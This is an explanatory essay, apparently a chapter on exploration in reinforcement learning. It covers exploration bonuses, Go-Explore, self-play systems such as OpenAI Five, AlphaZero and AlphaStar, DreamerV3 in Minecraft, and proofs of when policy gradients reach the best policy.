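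The environment also has to limit the number of ways to be different. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls so that robots could wander into empty space, where every new spot counted as novel. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 runs out of 100, and the standard version in 2. Novelty search can avoid local optima, but if there are endless ways to be new, nothing steers it toward the useful ones.

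### Exploration bonuses

Exploration bonuses keep the game's reward and add a second one for novelty, so that an ordinary gradient method can follow both. At each step the agent receives

rₜ = eₜ + iₜ

where eₜ is the reward from the game and iₜ is the bonus. The simplest bonus depends on how often the agent has been in the current state. If it has been there n times, the bonus might be 1/√n. In the fifty-step chain, such a bonus would pay the agent for each unfamiliar state it reached, creating a slope long before it ever finished. The bonus then fades as the state becomes familiar.

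Counting how often an agent has seen each screen works poorly, because the same image seldom appears twice. In 2016 a DeepMind group instead estimated counts from how similar a screen was to earlier ones. Adding a reward bonus for screens with low estimated counts let DQN explore 15 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, with an average score of 3,700 and a best of 6,600.

Burda and colleagues' random network distillation uses prediction error instead. A neural network with fixed random weights turns each screen into a list of meaningless numbers. A second network learns to predict those numbers, training on the screens the agent has seen. Its error is larger on unfamiliar screens, so the error can serve as the bonus.

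Predicting meaningless numbers avoids a weakness of the more obvious approach, rewarding the agent when it fails to predict what will happen next. An agent rewarded that way can get stuck in front of a television showing static, because static is always unpredictable. The same problem arose in Montezuma's Revenge when the researchers made the game randomly repeat some of the agent's actions, a common precaution against memorising a fixed sequence. An agent rewarded for prediction errors averaged 400 points. It ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, because it could never predict whether its next step would take it across the boundary.

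On Montezuma's Revenge, proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method, averaged 8,152 points with random network distillation's exploration bonus and 2,497 without it. An average human player scores 4,753. Each run in this comparison used 1.97 billion frames, or more than a year of continuous play. In a separate experiment, one run visited all 24 rooms of the first level and scored 17,500. Agents trained on the bonus alone, without the game's reward, consistently found more than half of the rooms.

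Burda and colleagues found that the novelty bonus was enough for short-term choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not for decisions that must be coordinated over a long time. The agent saved keys only rarely, by accident, because the extra novelty bonus didn't make up for the points it lost. On Pitfall, a jungle game with even rarer rewards, it never earned a positive reward.

Some of the earlier gains may have come from better learners and longer training rather than from the bonuses themselves. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, tested several bonuses with the same learning algorithm. The newer bonuses brought no significant improvement on Montezuma's Revenge or the other hard games. On games where exploration was easy, a bonus could do worse than occasional random actions.

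### Go-Explore

*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020; published in *Nature* in 2021) gave two reasons why exploration bonuses fall short. The first is detachment, in which the algorithm loses track of promising places. An agent may use up the bonus along one route, switch to another, and later have nothing to lead it back to where the first route stopped. The second is derailment, in which the random actions meant for exploring stop the agent from reaching a distant place that it must get to before it can explore further.

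Their method, Go-Explore, separates returning from exploring. It keeps an archive of every kind of place the agent has reached, along with the best sequence of actions for getting there. It treats screens that look alike at low resolution as the same place. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. Choose a place from the archive, favouring promising ones.
2. Return to it by restoring the simulator to the saved state.
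3. Explore from there with up to 100 random actions, usually repeating the previous one.
4. Save any new places, and replace an old sequence if the new one scores higher or is shorter.

In the fifty-step chain at p = 0.62, this removes the exponential growth. If the agent can always go back to the farthest step it has reached, each new step takes about 1.6 tries on average, and the whole chain takes about 81 tries instead of 24 billion episodes. The policy doesn't have to improve, because the archive saves the agent's partial progress.

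Go-Explore's search phase produces a fixed list of actions that would fail if the game varied even slightly. A second phase therefore trains a policy to play the game reliably. It uses the method from *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, which starts episodes near the end of a successful sequence and moves the start earlier as the agent improves. In 2002, Kakade and Langford had proposed varying the starting state, but somebody had to know roughly where a good plan leads, which Go-Explore finds out by searching.

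| Method | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no bonus | 2,497 | 0 |
| Random network distillation | 8,152 | −3 |
| Best earlier result listed by Ecoffet and colleagues | 11,618 | 0 |
| Go-Explore, using only the screen | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore with game knowledge, no restoring | 97,728 | 20,093 |
| Go-Explore with game knowledge and restoring | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Average human player | 4,753 | 6,463 |

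Go-Explore's highest score on Montezuma's Revenge beat the human world record of 1.2 million, and would have been higher without the benchmark's time limit. Go-Explore also beat average human scores on all eleven games that researchers considered hard to explore or had not yet solved. Agent57, a DeepMind program published at about the same time, used a different method to pass the human benchmark on every Atari game, though under easier test conditions.

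The contrast is clearest in a robotics experiment where a simulated arm had to pick up an object and put it on a particular shelf, sometimes behind a latched door. The arm earned a reward only for finishing the task. PPO never earned this reward in a billion frames, and neither did a method with a count-based bonus, even though it received extra reward for touching the object. Go-Explore found ways to put the object on each of the four shelves in one-fiftieth as many frames, and the policies trained from these solutions succeeded in 99 percent of trials.

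Go-Explore relies on a useful rule for deciding which situations count as the same, and on a simulator that can save and restore its state, which is impossible in the physical world. On Montezuma's Revenge, grouping situations by room, position, level and keys held, instead of by a shrunken image of the screen, raised the score about fortyfold. Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that doesn't restore saved states and instead uses PPO to train a policy to travel back through places the agent has already reached. This version still beat the earlier methods, and its trained policy found over four times as many new places as random actions did.

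In the first version, random search found the route, and reinforcement learning only made it reliable and improved its score. In the second, the agent learned through gradient updates to reach nearby goals, and the archive joined those short trips into a long one. Neither version found the route by following the gradient of the game's own score.

### The benchmarks since 2021

Researchers still use Montezuma's Revenge to compare methods that learn without an archive. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) tested a bonus for improving predictions, which an agent can't keep earning by watching a screen of static. Its agent made progress within 20 million steps, while random network distillation took 50 million. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) used a tree search guided by uncertainty and found a previously undocumented bug. If the player carries a key and jumps off the rope in a certain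 room, the game takes the key and awards points. The key in the first room eventually reappears, so an agent can repeat the trick forever without leaving the level, much like the lagoon loop in CoastRunners.

Newer games such as Craftax have more to discover. Craftax combines crafting, fighting and a dungeon with several levels, and rewards many separate achievements. In *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, Cornelisse (2026) trained a policy from scratch with PPO that reached 71 percent of the maximum return after 20 billion steps. A standard gradient method can make substantial progress in a complicated game if it receives intermediate rewards and enough training.

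Language models have changed the problem more. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) found that models that can read images had a persistent "knowing-doing gap" on the hard Atari games, partly because they controlled movement poorly. By 2026, agents were getting around this by writing programs to control movement. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won NetHack, a notoriously difficult dungeon game, on its third attempt. The model built its own software for playing and could consult the game's source code.

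In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four general-purpose agents one instruction, to defeat the Ender Dragon. That takes thousands of interdependent steps, from gathering materials with bare hands to destroying ten crystals that heal the dragon. The agents planned the work, divided it among themselves and wrote 2,783 programs. They died 605 times and won after 27 hours and 14 minutes. Such plans are much less distant for a language model than for DQN, because people have written so much about how to play both games.

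## Cases where the gradient reached unexpected strategies, 2016 to 2025

Go-Explore broke one long search into many short ones by keeping an archive of places to return to. Several other projects from these years got a similar effect from the way they set up training. Their agents learned long sequences of actions, including strategies the researchers had not imagined, because the next improvement was usually close to something the agent could already do.

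### Opponents of matching strength

In self-play, a program learns a game by playing against copies of itself, as Samuel's checkers program did with its Alpha and Beta versions. A beginner who played only against a world champion would lose every game, and a learner that gets the same reward in every episode can't tell which actions work better. Against an equal opponent, the learner wins about half its games, so every batch contains both wins and losses. The opponent improves along with the learner, so this stays true throughout training.

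*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. The paper rates the program on a scale where random play scores 0 and a lead of about 8.3 points means winning 80 percent of games. The version that beat the world champions in April 2019 scored 254, about thirty such leads above random play. A random player would almost never beat that version, but self-play divided the improvement into small steps, each of which raised the win rate immediately.

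OpenAI Five normally earned extra reward for things like collecting gold and destroying towers. In a smaller experiment, the team rewarded only the result of the game. A game takes about 20,000 decisions, 400 times as many as in the fifty-step chain. The agent still learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, though it needed far more games than with the extra rewards. It could learn from such long games because one side always wins, however badly both play, whereas the player in a single-player task might never win.

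### AlphaZero's search-and-train loop

DeepMind's AlphaZero combined self-play with search. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained it on chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), starting from random play and the rules of each game. Its neural network takes a board position and produces a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Training repeats four steps:

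1. At each position, a tree search simulates many possible continuations. It favours moves that it has tried less often, that have a high p, and that have led to positions with a high v.
2. The search converts the number of times it tried each move into a new set of probabilities, π, and the program picks its move from these. It does this for both players.
3. When the game ends, the program records the result z as −1, 0 or +1.
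4. The program adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π, and v closer to z.

The last step uses gradient descent to reduce the quantity

l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term measures the error in the predicted result. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those from the search, and the third keeps the parameters small.

AlphaZero's network follows a gradient, but not the reward gradient. Suppose the network gives the best move in some position a probability p of only 1 percent. The network calculates a score for each move and converts the scores into probabilities. The policy gradient would raise the move's score, on average, by p times the difference between the move's expected result and the policy's average result. Results run from −1 to +1, so that difference is at most 2 and the increase is at most 0.02. AlphaZero's update raises the score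 by π − p, where π is the share of the search's simulations spent on the move. If the search looks ahead, finds the move strong and spends 60 percent of its simulations on it, the increase is 0.59, about thirty times that maximum.

Schaul and colleagues found that plateaus disappeared when they showed a learner the right answers. AlphaZero's search generates its own answers, which are imperfect but usually better than the network's initial choices. Training on them can quickly teach the network a move it would hardly ever have played, and it gives the next search a better starting point.

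Much of the discovery therefore happens through search during play, while the network's parameters are fixed. The search needs the exact rules of the game to try out moves and replies without playing them. It also relies on the network to suggest promising moves, and Silver and colleagues added random noise to these suggestions so that the search would not always miss the same moves.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then the champion chess program, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In a 100-game match it won 28 games and drew the rest, although it examined about 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. During training it rediscovered the twelve most common human openings. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, credits it as the first program to show that a general method could also be strong.

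### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes agents that found strategies their designers had not foreseen, whereas AlphaZero's designers knew what good chess looked like. The agents learned through PPO and self-play, without tree search.

One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in a simulated world with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. An episode lasted 240 steps. For the first 40 percent, the seekers could not move and nobody earned a reward. At each later step, the hiders earned 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers earned the opposite. Nobody earned anything for touching a box or a ramp. The agents went through six stages.

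| Strategy | Team | Episodes of training so far |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | Early training |
| Building shelters out of boxes | Hiders | About 25 million |
| Climbing into shelters with a ramp | Seekers | About 100 million |
| Locking the ramps far from the shelter | Hiders | About 110 million |
| Riding on top of a box into the shelter | Seekers | About 380 million |
| Locking the boxes before building | Hiders | Later |

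Each team's new strategy changed what was worth learning for the other team. A ramp is little use to a seeker while the hiders are in the open, but once they are behind a wall of boxes, a seeker that uses the ramp to get over the wall earns reward on the remaining steps of the episode. The hiders could also improve their shelters gradually, because a box that blocked the seekers' view for even a few steps raised the hiders' reward.

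The researchers expected the game to end with the locked ramps. But the seekers then learned to push a box up to a locked ramp, climb the ramp onto the box and ride the box to the shelter. This worked because the simulation let agents push themselves along even when they weren't standing on the ground, and an agent gripping the box beneath it moved the box too. Baker and colleagues also saw hiders run away from the play area behind boxes, and both hiders and seekers exploit small errors in the simulated physics.

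For an untrained seeker, riding a box into a shelter is a distant plan. By the time the seekers learned it, they could already move boxes and climb ramps, so they had fewer new things to get right at once. It still took them about 270 million episodes, or some 65 billion time steps, after the hiders began locking the ramps. They could practice that much only because the simulation took little compute to run and a failed attempt had almost no consequences for them.

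The sequence also depended on how the researchers set up training. Their standard batch contained 64,000 short pieces of play. Batches half that size worked almost as well, but runs with 16,000 or 8,000 never converged. During training, a second network estimated future rewards as a baseline for each agent. When this network received only what the agent observed, rather than the full state of the world, the agents never got past using ramps.

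Variety also mattered. The agents reached all six stages when everything was randomised, but only two with one agent per team, seven identical boxes, fixed starting positions and no walls. This is probably because random layouts occasionally put a ramp right beside a shelter, where a seeker needs only a few lucky moves to get in. Kakade and Langford's varied starting states helped in the same way.

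In another version of the game, hiders could eat only while they were hidden, and the food kept reappearing at random within a central square. To collect it all, they needed a shelter large enough to enclose the square. They learned to build one after 15 billion time steps when the square's sides were a sixth as long as the play area's, and after 45 billion when they were a fifth as long. When the sides were a quarter as long, the hiders settled into a local optimum, building a small shelter and ignoring the food.

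In a third version, hiders had to protect food scattered around the centre, and the researchers hoped they would build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner before the seekers could move, and walled them in with boxes.

### What self-play missed in Dota 2

OpenAI Five played 80 percent of its training games against its current version and the rest against older ones, but it still missed some strategies. Dota 2 has a powerful creature called Roshan, which stays in one spot and drops a valuable item when a team kills it. Early in training the agents were too weak to fight Roshan and only got hurt when they went near it, so they had learned to stay away by the time they were strong enough to win.

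To solve this, the team varied Roshan's health at random between zero and its full value. In some games even weak agents could kill it, so they could discover the benefit first and then learn to manage harder fights. Berner and colleagues' explanation of the original difficulty would also fit the ten-step chain.

The agents also developed a habit of moving as a group of five along one of the map's three main paths and fighting whoever they met. This earned more in the short term but gave up the resources on the other two paths. The team called it a large local minimum, which is the same as a local optimum but measured in error instead of reward. They began assigning each agent to certain paths at random and penalising it for leaving them. A later comparison found little benefit from this, so the agents might have broken the habit anyway.

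While debugging, a team member found that setting 128 of the network's parameters to zero made the program win about 55 percent of games against the unaltered version. Berner and colleagues believe training had never found this improvement because it left the total of the extra rewards about the same, so the gradient provided almost no signal that the change was useful.

### Human games and a league for StarCraft II

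StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build an economy and an army, was harder still for self-play. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) gives an example. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will use aircraft badly at first and lose more often, so the gradient favours ground units. To benefit from aircraft, the agent would need to carry out a precise series of actions over thousands of steps, which random exploration will almost never produce. It therefore stays in a local optimum without sampling the success that would reinforce a better strategy.

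DeepMind used recordings of human games to train its program AlphaStar. The program first learned to predict what human players would do, and this alone made it better than 84 percent of players. During reinforcement learning, DeepMind penalized it for straying too far from this imitation policy, and in some games also rewarded it for following a strategy taken from a human game, such as building in a particular order. This kept many human strategies in use long enough for AlphaStar to improve them.

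Vinyals and colleagues measured how much human data helped in a simplified setting with one map, one match-up and 10 billion training steps. The agent that made full use of human data reached a rating of 1,540, and an agent trained only by imitation reached 936. Without human data, the agent reached only 149, below the 418 of the game's "very easy" computer opponent. More training might have narrowed the gap, but Google DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) concluded that a system without prior knowledge would have "almost no chance" of finding successful strategies.

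In games like this, an agent trained by self-play may also learn to beat its latest version while forgetting how to beat an older one. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, it could cycle from rock to paper to scissors forever, improving against its current opponent each time without getting better overall. Playing against a mixture of all its past versions can prevent such cycles, but DeepMind found this did not produce strong enough StarCraft players.

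The team therefore trained a league of agents with different roles. The main agents tried to beat every agent in the league. Main exploiters played only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses, and league exploiters looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league. The team periodically reset the exploiters to the policy learned from human games so that they would look for new weaknesses. In the simplified setting, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824. After 44 days of training, the final program ranked above 99.8 percent of human players.

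### Diamonds in Minecraft

A player looking for a diamond in Minecraft starts with nothing, gathers wood and makes a succession of better tools. The game has no opponent whose growing strength could provide a series of progressively harder tasks. Finding a diamond takes experienced players about 20 minutes on average, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, according to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025).

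Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, described DreamerV3, the first program to collect diamonds without learning from human play or from a sequence of lessons adapted to its progress. *Nature* published the work in 2025 as *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*. However, the program earned rewards along the way, one for the first time it obtained each of twelve items in an episode: a log, a plank, a stick, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and a diamond.

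These twelve rewards matter because DreamerV3 discounts the future by 0.3 percent per step, so a reward 24,000 steps away keeps about 10⁻³¹ of its value. If the diamond were the only reward, collecting the first log would be worth almost nothing to the agent. With all twelve, the agent is never more than one item away from the next reward.

Hafner and colleagues also used a setting that makes blocks easier to break. In the ordinary game, breaking a block takes a short chain of actions, because the player has to hold a button down for a while, and an agent that chooses its actions at random keeps letting go.

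DreamerV3's other advantage is a learned world model, a network that predicts what the agent will observe next, and what reward it will get, after each action. The program uses it as follows:

1. The agent plays the game and stores its experience.
2. The world model learns to predict the stored observations and rewards.
3. Starting from stored situations, the world model generates imagined sequences 16 steps long.
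4. A network called the critic estimates the reward that will follow after those 16 steps.
5. The policy learns from the imagined sequences, using Williams's REINFORCE formula with the critic's estimates as a baseline.

The policy therefore still follows an estimated reward gradient, but it can practise many times on each piece of real experience. The critic also passes value back to earlier steps. If owning a furnace usually leads to iron, the critic learns to give furnaces a high value, so an imagined sequence that ends with one scores well even though the iron is more than 16 steps away. The world model learns from every image, whether or not there was a reward. Performance across 14 test tasks suffered far more when Hafner and colleagues stopped the world model from learning to reconstruct images than when they stopped it from learning from rewards.

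Every DreamerV3 agent found diamonds in Minecraft within 100 million steps. Several other strong methods got as far as the iron pickaxe but never found a diamond, so the sequence of rewards was not enough by itself. DreamerV3's world model helps the agent master each step quickly enough to spend much of its time exploring the next. The agent still has to find its first diamond by exploring, because the model has little basis for predicting what a diamond is worth until then.

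The follow-up system in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* learned from a fixed collection of recorded play, without practicing in the game itself. To reach diamonds, it followed a list of prompts, each naming the next item to get. People had again divided the plan into steps, this time with prompts instead of rewards.

### Do large networks have bad local optima?

According to one general argument, large neural networks should rarely get trapped in poor local optima. A network with millions of parameters can change in millions of independent directions, so when its results are poor, at least one of those directions will probably improve them.

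Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) argued in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* that the main obstacle in large neural networks is the saddle point, where the landscape is level but rises in some directions and falls in others. Plateaus surround these points and can slow learning so much that it seems to have reached a local optimum. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014) analysed a simplified mathematical model of a network in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*. Poor local optima became exponentially rarer as the network grew, though small networks could still get stuck. The best of the optima that remained were close to the best possible result.

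The result relies on assumptions that real networks violate, such as independence between variables. Choromanska and colleagues still found similar behaviour in computer simulations. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020) call these assumptions "very strong" in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, where they extend the analysis to a wider class of networks and find both strengths and weaknesses in the approach.

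This evidence comes from supervised learning, in which a network learns from a fixed set of examples with the right answers attached. In reinforcement learning, an uphill direction may exist without the gradient leading the learner along it. The ten-step chain can show this if each step gets its own probability, p₁ to p₁₀, all starting at 0.5. The average return is then

J = p₁p₂…p₁₀ + 0.1(1 − p₁)

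An uphill route now leads from the starting point to the best policy. The agent can first raise p₂ through p₁₀, which slightly increases its return throughout. Once those nine probabilities pass about 0.77, raising p₁ also increases the return. With only one parameter, no such route existed.

But the gradient leads elsewhere, because at the start the slope for p₁ is about −0.098, while the slope for each of the others is about 0.002. By the time p₁ reaches zero, the others have risen only to 0.505. The agent now always quits at the first step, so it gets no more practice at the other nine, and their slopes are zero.

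A supervised learner trained on recordings of successful runs would learn all ten steps, because steps two to ten would appear in its data whatever it did at step one. A reinforcement learner's training data comes from its own policy, so a skill that the policy stops using also disappears from the data.

Even with about 159 million parameters, OpenAI Five sometimes quickly learned never to use a new action the team had given it control of, so it never explored the few situations where the action would have helped. In a second training run, an item called the Divine Rapier set off a feedback loop that made the agents worse. The original run had avoided this, perhaps because the team introduced the item later. Google DeepMind describes a similar cycle in StarCraft, where sound strategies look less and less effective because the agent has abandoned them for one that is easier to improve.

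Larger networks help in reinforcement learning. Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 at six sizes, from 12 million to 400 million parameters, and the larger versions scored higher after less experience. More accurate predictions could explain this improvement, so it doesn't show that the larger versions were better at escaping local optima.

In self-play, the reward landscape also changes as opponents learn. A shelter that no seeker can enter may be a local optimum for the hiders, but only until the seekers learn to use ramps. The hide-and-seek agents left several such optima because their opponents had changed. Their network had only 1.6 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as OpenAI Five's.

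## Proofs of when policy gradients reach the best policy, 2018 to 2021

Until about 2018, policy gradient methods were usually guaranteed only to approach a stationary point, a policy at which the slope is zero in every direction. The best policy is a stationary point, but so are local optima and saddle points. Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2019), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to (Almost) Locally Optimal Policies*, point out that some researchers overstated this guarantee by writing as if the methods always reached a local optimum. They showed that a learner that takes a larger step at regular intervals can escape saddle points and get close to a local optimum. They did not aim for the best policy, because finding it can be computationally intractable.

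Around the same time, other theorists found that some important kinds of problem have no bad stationary points. In those problems, a learner that follows the exact gradient cannot get stuck permanently, although it may still be very slow.

### A trap that contains the best policy

*Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019) begins with a small example in which policy gradients can fail to reach the best policy. An agent can be in a left state or a right state, and at each step it chooses which one to be in next. Staying on the left carries a penalty of 1, staying on the right carries none, and switching states carries a penalty of 2. If the agent gives enough weight to future penalties, the best policy is to go right and stay there.

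The policy has one parameter, θ, which is the probability of choosing right. It is the same in both states, so θ = 1 is the best policy. After the first step, the agent is on the right with probability θ, and its expected cost per step is

(1 − θ)(1 + θ) + θ × 2(1 − θ) = 1 + 2θ − 3θ²

This is 1 when θ is 0, rises to about 1.33 when θ is one third, and falls to 0 when θ is 1. An agent that starts below one third therefore reduces its cost by choosing right less often, and ends up always choosing left. The cost of the first step moves the dividing line slightly. The agent gets trapped even though it has the exact gradient and the best policy is one it could choose.

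The problem arises because both states share one parameter. When θ is close to 0, the agent would do better to stay put in either state, but it can't learn to stay on the right without also becoming more likely to leave the left. With a separate parameter for each state, it could first learn to stay on the right. Moving there from the left would then bring a single penalty of 2, while staying on the left would bring a penalty of 1 at every step. With a discount of ten percent per step, the penalties for staying on the left forever total 10, so the gradient would favour moving. This only works if some episodes start on the right. Otherwise the agent may rarely be there to learn, as in Kakade and Langford's two-state example.

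### Linear-quadratic control

The first clean positive result was for linear-quadratic control, a standard engineering problem in which a controller must keep a system near a target, as when an autopilot keeps an aircraft level. The system's next state is a linear function of its current state and the controller's action, and the penalty at each step grows with the squares of the distance from the target and the effort.

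In the simplest version, the state is a single number x, and the controller changes it by −kx at each step. The only parameter is k. If x starts at 1 and each step costs x² plus the square of the change, the total cost is

C(k) = (1 + k²) / (2k − k²)

for k between 0 and 2. Outside that range the controller never brings x to zero, and the cost is infinite. Inside it, the cost has a single valley with its lowest point at k ≈ 0.62, so small steps downhill from anywhere in the range lead there.

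With more dimensions the landscape is harder to analyse. Two controllers can both work well while the one halfway between them is unstable and has infinite cost. Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, nevertheless proved that following the gradient leads to the best controller. They showed that the cost has a property called gradient domination:

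C(K) − C(K*) ≤ λ × ‖∇C(K)‖²

K is the current controller, K* is the best one, and λ is a constant that depends on the problem. If the cost is well above its minimum, the left side is large, so the gradient must also be large. The learner therefore can't get stuck on a plateau or in a poor local optimum.

The proof requires starting states that vary in every direction, because otherwise a controller could be bad in a direction that training never tests. It also requires the first controller to be stable, so that its cost is finite. Fazel and colleagues proved that the learner doesn't need the exact gradient. It can estimate the gradient by simulating slightly altered controllers, and the number of simulations it needs grows only polynomially with the relevant quantities.

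This problem is very different from finding a distant plan because the controller incurs a cost at every step. The cost changes smoothly with the controller's behaviour, so it gets useful feedback from the beginning. Researchers have since examined harder versions. *On the Gradient Domination of the LQG Problem* (2025), for example, covers controllers that have only noisy and incomplete measurements.

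### Bhandari and Russo's conditions

Bhandari and Russo wanted to know why the gradient succeeds in linear-quadratic control but fails in their two-state example. They looked at a simpler, one-step problem, in which the agent may change its action now but must go back to its current policy afterwards. Policy iteration, a classical method, solves this problem in every state, adopts the resulting policy, and repeats until it can find no further improvement.

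They proved that every stationary point is a best policy if, apart from some technical requirements, three conditions hold:

1. For every policy the learner can represent, it can also represent the policy that solves the one-step problem in all states at once. Bhandari and Russo call this closure under policy improvement.
2. The one-step problem has no bad stationary points of its own.
3. Training starts from a wide enough range of states to cover all those that a best policy visits.

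The proof relies on the fact that, at the current policy, the gradient of the many-step objective equals the gradient of the one-step objective, averaged over the states the agent visits. If the many-step gradient is zero, the one-step gradient is too. The second condition then implies that no policy the agent can represent would do better on the one-step problem. The first condition extends this to all policies, so no single change of action would help in any state the agent visits. Because training covers the states that matter, the policy must be the best one.

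The two-state example violates the first condition because, when θ is near 0, the one-step improvement is to stay put in both states, which no single value of θ can express. A table with a separate entry for every state and action satisfies the condition. So does linear-quadratic control, where improving a linear controller produces another linear controller. Bhandari and Russo also apply the theorem to stopping problems, in which the policy is a threshold for when to stop.

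These conditions are sufficient, but the first is stronger than having the best policy available. If it holds only approximately, Bhandari and Russo still prove a limit on how bad a stationary point can be. They acknowledge that they set exploration aside by assuming a simulator that can start episodes in all the important parts of the problem.

### Gradient domination and the mismatch coefficient

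Having no bad stationary points doesn't rule out a long plateau. Agarwal and colleagues proved an inequality for policies stored as a table of probabilities that shows when a small gradient is good news:

V* − V ≤ 1 / (1 − γ) × max over s of d*(s) / μ(s) × G

V* is the best possible return, and V is the current policy's return. G measures how fast the training return would rise if the learner moved from its current policy toward the one that looks best from the gradient alone. If G is small, V must be close to V*, unless one of the other factors is large.

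The middle factor, called the distribution mismatch coefficient, is the same ratio as in Kakade and Langford's 2002 bound. It is large when the best policy often visits states where training rarely starts. A sharper form of the inequality replaces the starting probability μ(s) with how often the current policy visits s during training, so the factor can be small even when training rarely starts in those states, if the agent often reaches them on its own.

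In the ten-step chain, the best policy reaches the last step in every episode. An agent that starts at the beginning and continues with probability 0.5 gets there once in 512 episodes. Ignoring discounting, the ratio at the last step is therefore 512. In the fifty-step chain it is about 560 trillion. The inequality still holds with ratios that large, but it guarantees nothing useful.

Agarwal and colleagues also calculated how many updates the learner needs to come within ε of the best return. With S states, A actions and a mismatch coefficient of D, this number is at most about

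64 γ S A D² / ((1 − γ)⁶ ε²)

For ten states, two actions, equally likely starts and a discount of one percent per step, getting within 0.1 could take as many as 10¹⁹ updates. This estimate is extremely pessimistic, and *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (Cen and Chi, 2023) lists a later proof that improves it by a factor of about (1 − γ)ε. More importantly, the bound grows only polynomially with the number of states, as long as D does too.

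### The ten-step chain with varied starts

The ten-step chain shows how starting episodes at different steps affects the gradient. In the version where each step has its own probability of continuing (p₁ to p₁₀, all initially 0.5), the agent learned to quit immediately when every episode started at the first step.

Now let episodes start at each of the ten positions equally often. The average training return becomes

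J = (1/10) × [ p₁₀ + p₉p₁₀ + … + p₁p₂…p₁₀ + 0.1(1 − p₁) ]

The table shows the slopes before training, and how long each probability takes to reach 1 with exact gradients and the usual step size of 0.05.

| Step | Slope, starting only at step 1 | Slope, starting anywhere | Updates to reach 1, starting anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.002 | +0.20 | about 40 |
| 9 | +0.002 | +0.10 | about 50 |
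| 5 | +0.002 | +0.006 | about 100 |
| 2 | +0.002 | +0.0006 | about 160 |
| 1 | −0.098 | −0.0098 | about 230 |

The agent learns the chain backwards. An episode that starts at step 10 needs only one correct choice, so p₁₀ rises quickly. That makes reaching step 10 more valuable, which steepens the slope for p₉, and so on back to the first step.

At the first step, p₁ initially falls, because quitting for 0.1 is still better than attempting nine more steps that the agent can't yet do. It reaches 0.47 after about 75 updates. By then the agent is good enough at the later steps that continuing is worth more than 0.1, and p₁ starts to rise.

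Varied starts also make success much easier to sample. The untrained agent now finishes about one episode in ten, up from one in 1,024. In the fifty-step chain, starting anywhere raises the rate from one in 1.1 quadrillion to one in 50, and the agent can learn all fifty steps in a few thousand exact updates. Varying the starts even removes the trap from the original ten-step chain, in which all steps share a single p, because episodes that start near the end push p up more strongly than the reward for quitting pushes it down.

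Bhandari and Russo proved a general version of this backward argument for tasks with a fixed number of stages, where the policy has separate parameters for each stage. At any stationary point, the policy must be the best possible at the last stage, so it must also be the best possible at the second-to-last stage, and so on back to the first. The result holds without closure under policy improvement, as long as the learner can represent a best policy, the one-step problem has no bad stationary points once later play is the best possible, and episodes can begin partway through.

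### Softmax policies

Most practical systems don't adjust probabilities directly. They give each action a score and convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

π(a | s) = exp(θ(s, a)) / Σ exp(θ(s, b))

The sum runs over all the actions b available in state s. The slope for each score is then

1 / (1 − γ) × d(s) × π(a | s) × A(s, a)

where d(s) is the share of time the agent spends in state s during training, and the advantage A(s, a) is how much better action a is than the policy's average choice there. As in the comparison with AlphaZero's update, the factor π(a | s) weakens the push toward any action the policy rarely chooses. A small gradient therefore no longer implies a good policy, even with a mismatch coefficient close to 1.

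Agarwal and colleagues proved that a softmax learner with a table of scores still reaches the best policy eventually, if training sometimes starts in every state. They could not say how long this takes, and conjectured that it could be exponentially slow. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, then proved that after t updates the shortfall is at most a constant divided by t. With only one state, the bound is

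shortfall ≤ 1 / (c² t)

where c is the lowest probability that the best action has at any point in training. The bound for many states also contains 1/c², along with the mismatch coefficient and the discount.

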